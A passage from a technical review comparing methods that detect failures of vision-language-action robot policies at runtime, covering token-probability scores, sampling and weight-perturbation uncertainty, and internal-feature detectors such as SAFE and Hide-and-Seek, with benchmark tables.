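| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 (%) | π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 (%) | π0, LIBERO-10 (%) | π0, SimplerEnv (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest NLL | 53.8 | 69.4 | – | – |
| Variance of ten movements | 65.4 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 67.9 |
| Cluster entropy | 51.4 | 80.5 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
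| STAC | – | 85.3 | 47.9 | 62.2 |
| STAC-Single | – | 81.2 | 69.4 | 70.4 |

For OpenVLA, the variance of sampled movements was a clearly better failure signal than any of the plain token scores, with a standard deviation across splits of only 2.5 points. This signal also works for π0, which has no token probabilities.

Cluster entropy may have performed poorly for OpenVLA partly because of how the researchers tuned it. They had to set a limit on how far apart two movements could be and still share a cluster. For π0-FAST they tried eight limits from 0.01 to 5, and 0.2 worked best. For OpenVLA they tried only 0.01 and 0.05. If the limit is too small, nearly every movement forms its own cluster and the entropy stays near its maximum, ln 10, whatever the robot is doing.

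STAC had the highest ROC-AUC of any method *SAFE* tested on π0-FAST in simulation, slightly above the detectors that use internal features. π0-FAST's failures in simulation mostly involved unstable movements, which STAC should detect. For π0 on the same tasks, STAC did no better than guessing. STAC-Single also did poorly on the real arm. Its ROC-AUC on unseen tasks was 38.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so failed attempts tended to have more consistent plans than successful ones. This could be because a robot that has stopped moving keeps making the same plan.

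Generating ten movements instead of one took π0 1.52 times as long. It took π0-FAST 2.21 times as long, which would raise its time per chunk from 750 milliseconds to about 1.7 seconds. *SAFE* considered sampling ten movements too slow for a real robot and used only simulation to test the methods that require it.

### Disagreement after small changes to the model

Sampling from one model can miss what the model doesn't know, and training several large VLAs to compare them would be expensive. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty* instead compares one trained model with slightly altered copies of itself. For selected weight matrices W with d inputs, version k uses

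$$W_k = W + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}\,A_k B_k^{\top}$$

A_k and B_k are random matrices with only 64 columns each, so they take far less memory than a full set of new weights. The number σ sets the size of the change. Each altered version stays fixed for the whole rollout, and the original model still controls the robot.

The original π0.5 and four altered versions start from the same noise, so any disagreement between their action chunks comes from their different weights. The researchers average the variance between the five chunks over all steps and dimensions, and then over the last five decisions.

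The main alternatives were the variance of five ordinary samples and the action entropy from FIPER, the detector introduced in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. With five samples, the action entropy can't exceed ln 5, or about 1.61. It uses only the hand's position, not its rotation or the gripper.

The simulated tests used 6,000 rollouts from 12 LIBERO suites with altered object positions, object appearance or surroundings. The real-robot test used 30 successful and 20 failed attempts to put a black cup in a box, by a policy trained with a green cup. Alarm thresholds came from successful rollouts in familiar conditions.

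| Score | ROC-AUC, simulation (%) | Balanced accuracy, simulation (%) | ROC-AUC, real arm (%) | Balanced accuracy, real arm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER's action entropy | 84.3 | 70.6 | 71.6 | 72.5 |
| Variance of five samples | 81.4 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Variance of five model versions | 86.6 | 76.0 | 86.2 | 82.5 |

Changing the weights gave a higher ROC-AUC than ordinary sampling on all 12 simulated suites. Its lead over FIPER's action entropy is less certain because each method scored higher on six suites. Much of the difference in their averages comes from the Object suite with moved objects, where changing the weights scored 64.0% and action entropy scored 42.8%. Without that suite, the averages are 88.6% and 88.0%. On the real arm, 50 rollouts are too few to rank the methods reliably.

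All of these scores use the peak over the whole rollout, and the paper doesn't mention equalising rollout lengths. The absolute values may therefore be too high, although the comparison between methods should be less affected. Some suites also had very few failures, such as Spatial with altered objects, where the robot failed in only 11 of 500 attempts.

The method requires no further training of the policy, but σ has to be tuned. The best value for π0.5 was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm. On the real arm's tuning set, σ = 0.3 gave a ROC-AUC of only 40%, compared with 75% for σ = 0.1. The researchers needed ten failed rollouts to make this comparison, so a developer with only successful rollouts would have to guess the value of σ.

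Comparing the original with just one altered version gave an average ROC-AUC of 85.2% in simulation, more than the 81.4% from five ordinary samples. The method therefore needs less computation than it first appears to, although each decision still requires an extra run of the policy. The experiments covered only policies with continuous outputs, so they don't show whether the same changes would reveal failures that OpenVLA's or π0-FAST's token probabilities miss.

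## Detectors that read the model's internal features

A token-based VLA computes its token probabilities from vectors inside the network, and a detector can take those vectors directly as input. In most tests that include both approaches, the best such detector separates failures from successes better than any plain token score. But these detectors usually learn from labeled recordings of failures, which the plain scores don't use, so part of their advantage may come from the labels.

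### What the vectors contain

Just before OpenVLA generates a token, the last layer of its language model produces a vector h of 4,096 numbers. The output layer then computes the logit of each bin k as a weighted sum of those numbers:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h$$

If a vector v is perpendicular to the weight vectors w_k of all 256 bins, then h and h + v give the same logits and therefore the same probabilities over the bins. At least 3,840 independent directions (4,096 − 256) have this property. The model could use one of them to represent whether the gripper is holding a bowl, for example, while giving the lifting movement a probability of 0.95 either way. The token scores would be identical, but a detector that reads h could distinguish the two situations.

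This argument shows only that the vectors could contain extra information. Experiments are needed to determine whether they contain useful information about failure.

OpenVLA produces seven such vectors per decision, one for each token. *SAFE* tries the first, the last and the average, and keeps whichever works best on seen tasks. For π0, which has no tokens, it takes the vectors the network uses to compute the velocity. Park and colleagues average over all seven positions and all 32 layers of OpenVLA, then over windows of four decisions. When they used one layer at a time, layers 20 to 31 generally did best, but the good layers differed by only about three points of balanced accuracy. They note that averaging over the seven positions may hide failures that show up in only one part of the movement.

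*SAFE* plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that draws similar vectors close together without using information about outcomes. For π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, vectors from failing attempts at different tasks gathered in one region. In one attempt, the vectors entered this region only after the robot dropped a pot. Vectors from OpenVLA's failures formed many small clusters instead, which *SAFE* links to the robot freezing or shaking in one position. On the real arm, the plot didn't clearly separate failures from successes.

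### Distance to past successes and failures

The simplest feature detectors store the vectors from past rollouts in two sets, one for successes and one for failures. The failure score of a new vector e_t is the difference between its distances to the two sets:

$$s_t = d(e_t, E_{\text{success}}) - d(e_t, E_{\text{failure}})$$

In the k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) version, d is the average distance to the k closest vectors in the set. If a new vector is on average 0.30 from its five nearest successes and 0.10 from its five nearest failures, its score is 0.20. *SAFE* tries both Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which depends only on the vectors' directions.

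Mahalanobis distance instead summarises each set by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the vectors spread around the mean:

$$d(e) = \sqrt{(e-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e-\mu)}$$

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector is from the mean of a set, relative to the set's normal variation in that direction. Suppose a set has a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, with no correlation between them. A vector 0.5 from the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5 if it deviates along the first axis and 5 if it deviates along the second.

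A third version, PCA-KMeans, compresses the vectors, groups them into clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre.

All three versions put every vector from a failed rollout into the failure set, including those from before anything went wrong. The failure set therefore contains many vectors from ordinary movements, which weakens the contrast between the sets.

### Learned novelty detectors

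Other detectors train a network to recognise familiar vectors. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network on the stored vectors to reproduce the outputs of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The trained network's error is usually small for vectors like those it trained on and large for others, so it measures novelty.

LogpZO uses flow matching, as π0 does, but learns a flow that carries feature vectors to random noise. If v(e, 0) is the learned velocity of a vector e at the start of the flow, e + v(e, 0) estimates where e would end up. The noise is densest around zero, so a large squared length ‖e + v(e, 0)‖² indicates an unusual vector.

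These detectors usually learn only from successes and flag anything unfamiliar as suspicious. *SAFE* and Park et al. instead trained one copy of the detector on successes and another on failures, then subtracted the second copy's score from the first's.

### SAFE's two networks

*SAFE* trains a small network to predict failure from the model's internal feature vectors. Both versions of *SAFE* learn from rollouts labelled only as successes or failures.

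SAFE-MLP applies a two-layer network g to each vector separately, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1 with the S-shaped function σ, and adds up these numbers over time:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

The label y is 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a successful one. The training loss pushes the running total towards t in failures and towards 0 in successes:

$$L_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_{\text{rollouts}} \Bigl[\, y \sum_t (t - s_t) + (1-y) \sum_t s_t \Bigr]$$

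Park and colleagues argue that this design treats later steps as stronger evidence of failure, because the target for the running total grows with t. But the output at each step also counts towards every later total. For a failed rollout of T steps, the loss can be rewritten as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (t - s_t) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} (T - \tau + 1)\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(g(e_\tau))\bigr)$$

In a 300-step failure, the first step's output therefore has 300 times the weight of the last step's. Because training gives the most weight to steps where the robot has hardly moved, it may lead SAFE-MLP to recognise difficult tasks and starting arrangements. This would fit the detector's results on π0-FAST, where it flagged 40% of failures after one time step.

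SAFE-LSTM uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a small recurrent network that keeps a memory of earlier vectors. Its output s_t is already between 0 and 1, and its loss is the standard one for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = -\sum_{\text{rollouts}} \sum_t \bigl[\, y \ln s_t + (1-y) \ln(1-s_t) \bigr]$$

If 70% of the training rollouts that reach a certain state end in failure, the loss is lowest when s_t is 0.7 at that state. *SAFE* gives the rarer outcome more weight, which shifts this value when successes and failures are unbalanced.

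Both networks are small to limit overfitting, and training one typically takes less than a minute.

### Finding the moment of failure

Both of *SAFE*'s losses label every step of a failed rollout as a failure. Park and colleagues plotted OpenVLA's vectors with these labels, and successes and failures overlapped heavily. When they instead labelled the steps before the failure began as successes, the two groups separated much more clearly. The vectors evidently reflect how the attempt is going at each step more than how it will end.

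Hide-and-Seek, the detector that Park and colleagues propose, learns which steps matter without anyone marking them. It uses an LSTM that outputs a score between 0 and 1, and trains it with two losses. One compares the peak scores of a failed and a successful rollout:

$$L_{\text{inter}} = \max\Bigl(0,\; m_r - \max_t s_t^{\text{failure}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\Bigr)$$

With the margin m_r = 1 used for OpenVLA, a failed attempt whose score peaks at 0.8 and a successful one whose score peaks at 0.3 give a loss of 0.5. Training raises the peak score of the failed attempt and lowers that of the successful one. It doesn't force the score up in a failed attempt while the robot is still performing well.

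The other loss applies within a failed rollout. It takes the largest one-step jump in the score as the estimated onset of failure, and asks for the average score after the onset to exceed the average before it by a margin m_o:

$$L_{\text{intra}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m_o - \bar s_{\text{after}} + \bar s_{\text{before}}\bigr)$$

The jump means little until the network has learned something about failure, so training starts with 50 passes through the data using only the first loss.

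To check the estimated onsets, Park and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mark the start of each failure on video. Four human raters agreed with its choices 90.7% of the time. For OpenVLA, the average onset was 40.1% of the way through the rollout using GPT-5.2's marks and 41.7% using the largest jump. These averages could agree even if individual estimates were wrong, but training the detector with GPT-5.2's onsets instead of the jumps hardly changed its accuracy.

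The first loss, which compares peaks, accounts for most of the detector's accuracy. Averaged over seen and unseen tasks, balanced accuracy for OpenVLA was 82.5% with this loss alone, 57.9% with the second alone and 84.3% with both. Accuracy also depends on the LSTM's memory of earlier steps. When Park and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each step separately, balanced accuracy on unseen tasks fell from 83.4% to 77.2%, about the same as SAFE-MLP's 77.5%.

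Hide-and-Seek's alarms also came closer to the onset of failure. On unseen OpenVLA tasks, they came an average of 2% of the rollout's length before it, while SAFE-MLP's came 27% after it. In a separate test, Hide-and-Seek sampled several action chunks from π0 at each decision and executed the one with the lowest failure score, and the robot's success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%.

### The direct comparison

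The table shows results on unseen tasks. The first three numeric columns are ROC-AUC from *SAFE*, and the last is balanced accuracy from Park and colleagues, for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10.

| Detector | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 (%) | π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 (%) | π0-FAST, real arm (%) | OpenVLA, balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest NLL | 53.8 | 69.4 | 48.6 | 52.5 |
| Largest entropy | 53.1 | 63.0 | 53.5 | 52.1 |
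| PCA-KMeans | 55.1 | 57.1 | 49.9 | 48.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.9 | 83.8 | 53.9 | 51.3 |
| Euclidean k-NN | 55.2 | 84.1 | 60.3 | – |
| Cosine k-NN | 69.5 | 84.6 | 59.5 | 63.9 |
| RND | 46.9 | 81.6 | 45.8 | 50.9 |
| LogpZO | 52.9 | 83.1 | 52.2 | 54.5 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 72.5 | 84.5 | 58.7 | 68.6 |
| SAFE-MLP | 73.5 | 80.4 | 64.2 | 77.5 |
| Hide-and-Seek | – | – | – | 83.4 |

SAFE-MLP beats the best token score by 20 points for OpenVLA, 11 for π0-FAST in simulation and 11 on the real arm. This comparison favors the token scores, because it uses whichever of the four turned out best in each column.

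The gap for OpenVLA is the most convincing, since Park and colleagues found a similar or larger gap with their own rollouts. The gap for π0-FAST in simulation is less certain, because the ROC-AUC of largest NLL varied widely across the three task splits.

*SAFE* also reports an average for each detector, but SAFE-MLP's average covers four settings and the token scores' averages cover only two, because token scores don't apply to π0. The averages are therefore not directly comparable. On unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP averages 78.0% and largest NLL averages 61.6%. On the two settings they share, SAFE-MLP averages 77.0%, which reduces its lead slightly, from 16.4 points to 15.3.

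The same correction affects the ranking of the feature detectors more. *SAFE* reports that its networks beat the best baseline by four to five points on unseen tasks, averaged over all four simulated settings. On the two token-based settings alone, cosine k-NN also averages 77.0%, and SAFE-LSTM averages 78.5%. For these policies, finding similar stored vectors worked about as well in simulation as training a network.

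Park and colleagues' figures need more caution because they appear to come from full-length rollouts. SAFE-MLP's running total can keep rising during a long failure, which makes an alarm more likely. Hide-and-Seek's network receives only the last 16 windows, or 64 decisions, so it can't count steps from the start, but a longer rollout still gives its score more chances to cross the threshold.

Task difficulty could also inflate the results in simulation. The vectors contain information about the instruction and the scene, so a detector could learn to recognise hard tasks. Neither paper reports ROC-AUC within each task. Keller and colleagues studied a related use of LIBERO-10, ranking tasks by how often the policy fails. They found that a score does well at this mainly by recognising how well the training demonstrations cover each task.

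*SAFE*'s real-arm test avoids this problem, and SAFE-MLP still beat the token scores there, though by less than for OpenVLA in simulation.

### Is it the features or the labels?

In *SAFE*'s LIBERO tests, the feature detectors learned from 210 labelled rollouts, 30 from each of seven tasks. For the token scores, *SAFE* used labelled rollouts only to choose between the current value and the running sum. A fairer comparison would use the same labels for both signals.

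*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* comes close to doing this by training a recurrent network on token probabilities. The next table compares its results with *SAFE*'s, again as ROC-AUC on unseen tasks. "Ordinary training" means using the final outcome as the target at every step, as SAFE-LSTM does.

| Signal and method | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 (%) | π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 (%) | π0-FAST, real arm (%) |
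|---|---|---|---|
| Best plain token score | 55.8 | 63.5 | 50.0 |
| Token probabilities, ordinary training | 72.3 | 82.5 | 53.3 |
| Token probabilities, temporal-difference training | 72.7 | 83.4 | 57.4 |
| Features, SAFE-LSTM | 72.5 | 84.5 | 58.7 |
| Features, SAFE-MLP | 73.5 | 80.4 | 64.2 |

In simulation, training with labels almost eliminates the gap, and a recurrent network trained on token probabilities does about as well as one trained on features. The two papers used different task splits, so differences of a few points mean little. On the real arm, features may still have an advantage, but this depends on which network and training method are compared.

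The probabilities therefore contain much of the useful information, even though they failed as plain scores. That information may be about movement rather than confidence, because if the network receives a probability for every bin, its input also shows which movement the robot is about to make. The network could learn, for example, that a robot that keeps choosing tiny movements is stuck. Comparing it with a network trained only on the chosen movements would show how much the probabilities add.

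The opposite test is to use features without any failures. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, do this with two policies that use flow matching, π0.5 and X-VLA. Their feature score first computes the mean and covariance of the last-layer vectors over the policy's training demonstrations, separately for each position s in the action chunk. It then takes the largest squared Mahalanobis distance over all positions:

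$$s_t = \max_s \; (f_s - \mu_s)^{\top}\,\Sigma_s^{-1}\,(f_s - \mu_s)$$

In a flow-matching policy, the vectors also depend on the random noise that the chunk starts from. The method therefore computes f_s from the same noise every time, so only a change in the robot's observations can change the score.

VLA-FAIL combines this score with a second one that measures how consistent the policy's plans are. Like STAC-Single, the second score compares overlapping action chunks, but it measures their difference relative to the robot's speed. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

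The researchers report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a detector catches more failures with fewer false alarms. It depends on how often the policy fails, so it isn't comparable with ROC-AUC. On LIBERO-Plus, the averages were:

| Policy | Features alone (%) | Plan consistency alone (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 87 | 96 | 94 |
| π0.5 | 64 | 75 | 72 |

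Without failure data, the features were less accurate than plan consistency, a simple check on the policy's outputs. On six real-world tasks for each of two policies, plan consistency did better in seven of the twelve cases and the features in three, with two ties. The features did better on tasks where the robot retried the same action endlessly or fell back on a default movement that didn't suit the scene. The policy's outputs can look consistent during those failures, so a feature score could complement a score based on outputs.

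Seligmann and colleagues didn't test the feature score on a policy that generates tokens, although they expect it to work with one. It is therefore unknown whether the feature score would beat plain token scores on the same rollouts.

### Rarity and the stage of the task

VLAConf, the detector from Huang and colleagues, also learns its ranking from successes alone. For each step of the successful demonstrations, the researchers generate a random vector of +1s and −1s, and a network learns to predict it from the policy's features. Because the vectors are random, the best prediction for a situation that occurs n times is the average of its n vectors. The expected square of each entry in that average is 1/n, which is 1 for a situation that occurs once and 0.04 for one that occurs 25 times, so a larger output indicates a rarer situation.

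The network also receives the step number, because the same state can be normal at one stage and worrying at another. For example, an open gripper is expected before a grasp but not after the robot has lifted the object. The method uses labelled successes and failures only at the end, to convert the score into a probability with Platt scaling, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

For π0.5 on three LIBERO suites, VLAConf, which learns only from successes, had a ROC-AUC of 87.6%. Logistic regression, which learned from labelled successes and failures, had 73.1%. DeepSVDD, which also learns only from successes, had 57.1%. This seems to show that a good method can work without training on failures, but the step number may explain part of the result.

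The evaluation compares rollouts at the same fraction of completion, and failures run longer, so they are compared at later steps than successes. Successful demonstrations contain few very late steps, so the network could give failures high scores just for running long. For OpenVLA halfway through the attempt, removing the step number worsened the Brier score from 0.107 to 0.166, almost the same as the 0.167 from always predicting each suite's success rate. Comparing successes and failures at the same step would show how much of the gain comes from the features.

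Keller and colleagues measure unfamiliarity without any outcome labels at all. Their score is the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is more certain near its data. Let Z be the stored feature vectors from the training demonstrations, k a measure of similarity between 0 and 1, K_ZZ the matrix of similarities among the stored vectors, and λ a small constant:

$$u(z) = 1 - k(z,Z)\,(K_{ZZ} + \lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z)$$

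With a single stored vector and λ near zero, the score is 1 − k², where k is the new vector's similarity to the stored one. A vector with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.19, and one with a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.99.

On SmolVLA, a small flow-matching policy, the score ranked LIBERO-10 tasks by failure rate about as well as the disagreement between two separately trained policies did, and was up to 50 times faster to compute. The ranking is useful for deciding which demonstrations to collect next, but it doesn't show that the score can detect a failure during a particular attempt.

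### Where features fail

RND's ROC-AUC for OpenVLA on unseen tasks was 46.9%, worse than guessing (50%) and all four token scores. On the real arm, it was 45.8%. *SAFE* attributes such results to overfitting to the training tasks. On a new task, the copy trained on successes and the copy trained on failures may both have large errors on every vector, so the difference between their errors is mostly noise. RND did much better for π0-FAST in simulation (81.6%), where failures from different tasks resemble one another.

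In Park and colleagues' test, Mahalanobis distance, PCA-KMeans and RND all had a lower balanced accuracy than largest NLL on unseen OpenVLA tasks, even though they had learned from failures. Trained networks can also do poorly on unseen tasks. For π0.5 on VLABench, another simulated benchmark, SAFE-LSTM had a balanced accuracy of 48.4% on such tasks. On *SAFE*'s real arm, SAFE-MLP's ROC-AUC fell from 86.8% on seen tasks to 64.2% on unseen ones, which means that much of what it learned was specific to the training tasks.

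A high ROC-AUC can also be misleading. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) trained linear probes on OpenVLA. Each probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in one internal vector, taken from layer 8, 10 or 16. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut the success rate on five LIBERO-10 tasks from 57% to 17%. The paper then tested whether the probes could identify the 15 steps before a failure.

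The best probe had a ROC-AUC of 97.2%. This score comes from comparing time steps within failed attempts, so it doesn't measure how well the probe separates failed attempts from successful ones. The attempts used for fitting and testing also had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The same probe's ROC-AUC fell to 68.9% when the camera image was shifted instead of partly covered.

With unaltered images, the probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt, and a robot that stopped that often would be of little use. The threshold is partly responsible. Mahato and Ren set it at the 95th percentile of the scores from individual steps, and an attempt has hundreds of steps, so some will exceed it however good the probe is. A conformal threshold based on whole rollouts would limit how many successful attempts trigger any alarm, though it would probably also miss more failures.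 Some of the warnings may also have been correct, because OpenVLA failed 43% of the time even with unaltered images.

### Cost, data and access

Feature detectors add little computation because the policy already computes most or all of the vectors they need. They differ from token scores mainly in what data and how much access to the policy they require.

| Detector | Data needed to build the score | Access to the policy | Added time per decision |
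|---|---|---|---|
| Plain token scores | None | Logits | Negligible |
| Network trained on token probabilities | Labelled successes and failures | Logits | One run of a small network |
| k-NN and Mahalanobis, as in *SAFE* | Labelled successes and failures | Internal vectors | Distance calculations |
| SAFE-MLP and SAFE-LSTM | Labelled successes and failures | Internal vectors | Under 1 ms |
| Hide-and-Seek | Labelled successes and failures | Internal vectors, from all layers for OpenVLA | About 1 ms |
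| VLA-FAIL | The policy's training demonstrations | Internal vectors and action chunks | 1 to 3 ms |
| VLAConf | Successful demonstrations, plus labelled rollouts for calibration | Internal vectors and robot state | About the same as plain token scores |

All of them also need some recorded rollouts to set an alarm threshold. For comparison, Park and colleagues tested a separate vision-language model that checked the camera images for signs of failure. It took 2.3 seconds per step, and its balanced accuracy, averaged over seen and unseen tasks, was 71.2%, compared with 84.3% for Hide-and-Seek.

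The choice of detector can depend on what a developer can get from the policy. A developer who can obtain only token probabilities can't use a feature detector. A flow-matching policy such as π0 has no token probabilities, but anyone who can run the model's code can read its internal vectors.

Feature detectors are also tied to one version of a policy. *SAFE* had to train separate detectors for two versions of π0 that different robots used, because the two versions' internal vectors weren't comparable. After retraining a policy, a developer using SAFE or Hide-and-Seek would probably have to record new successes and failures. VLA-FAIL needs only new thresholds and another pass over the demonstrations, which took about an hour for one real-world task. Plain token scores need only new thresholds.
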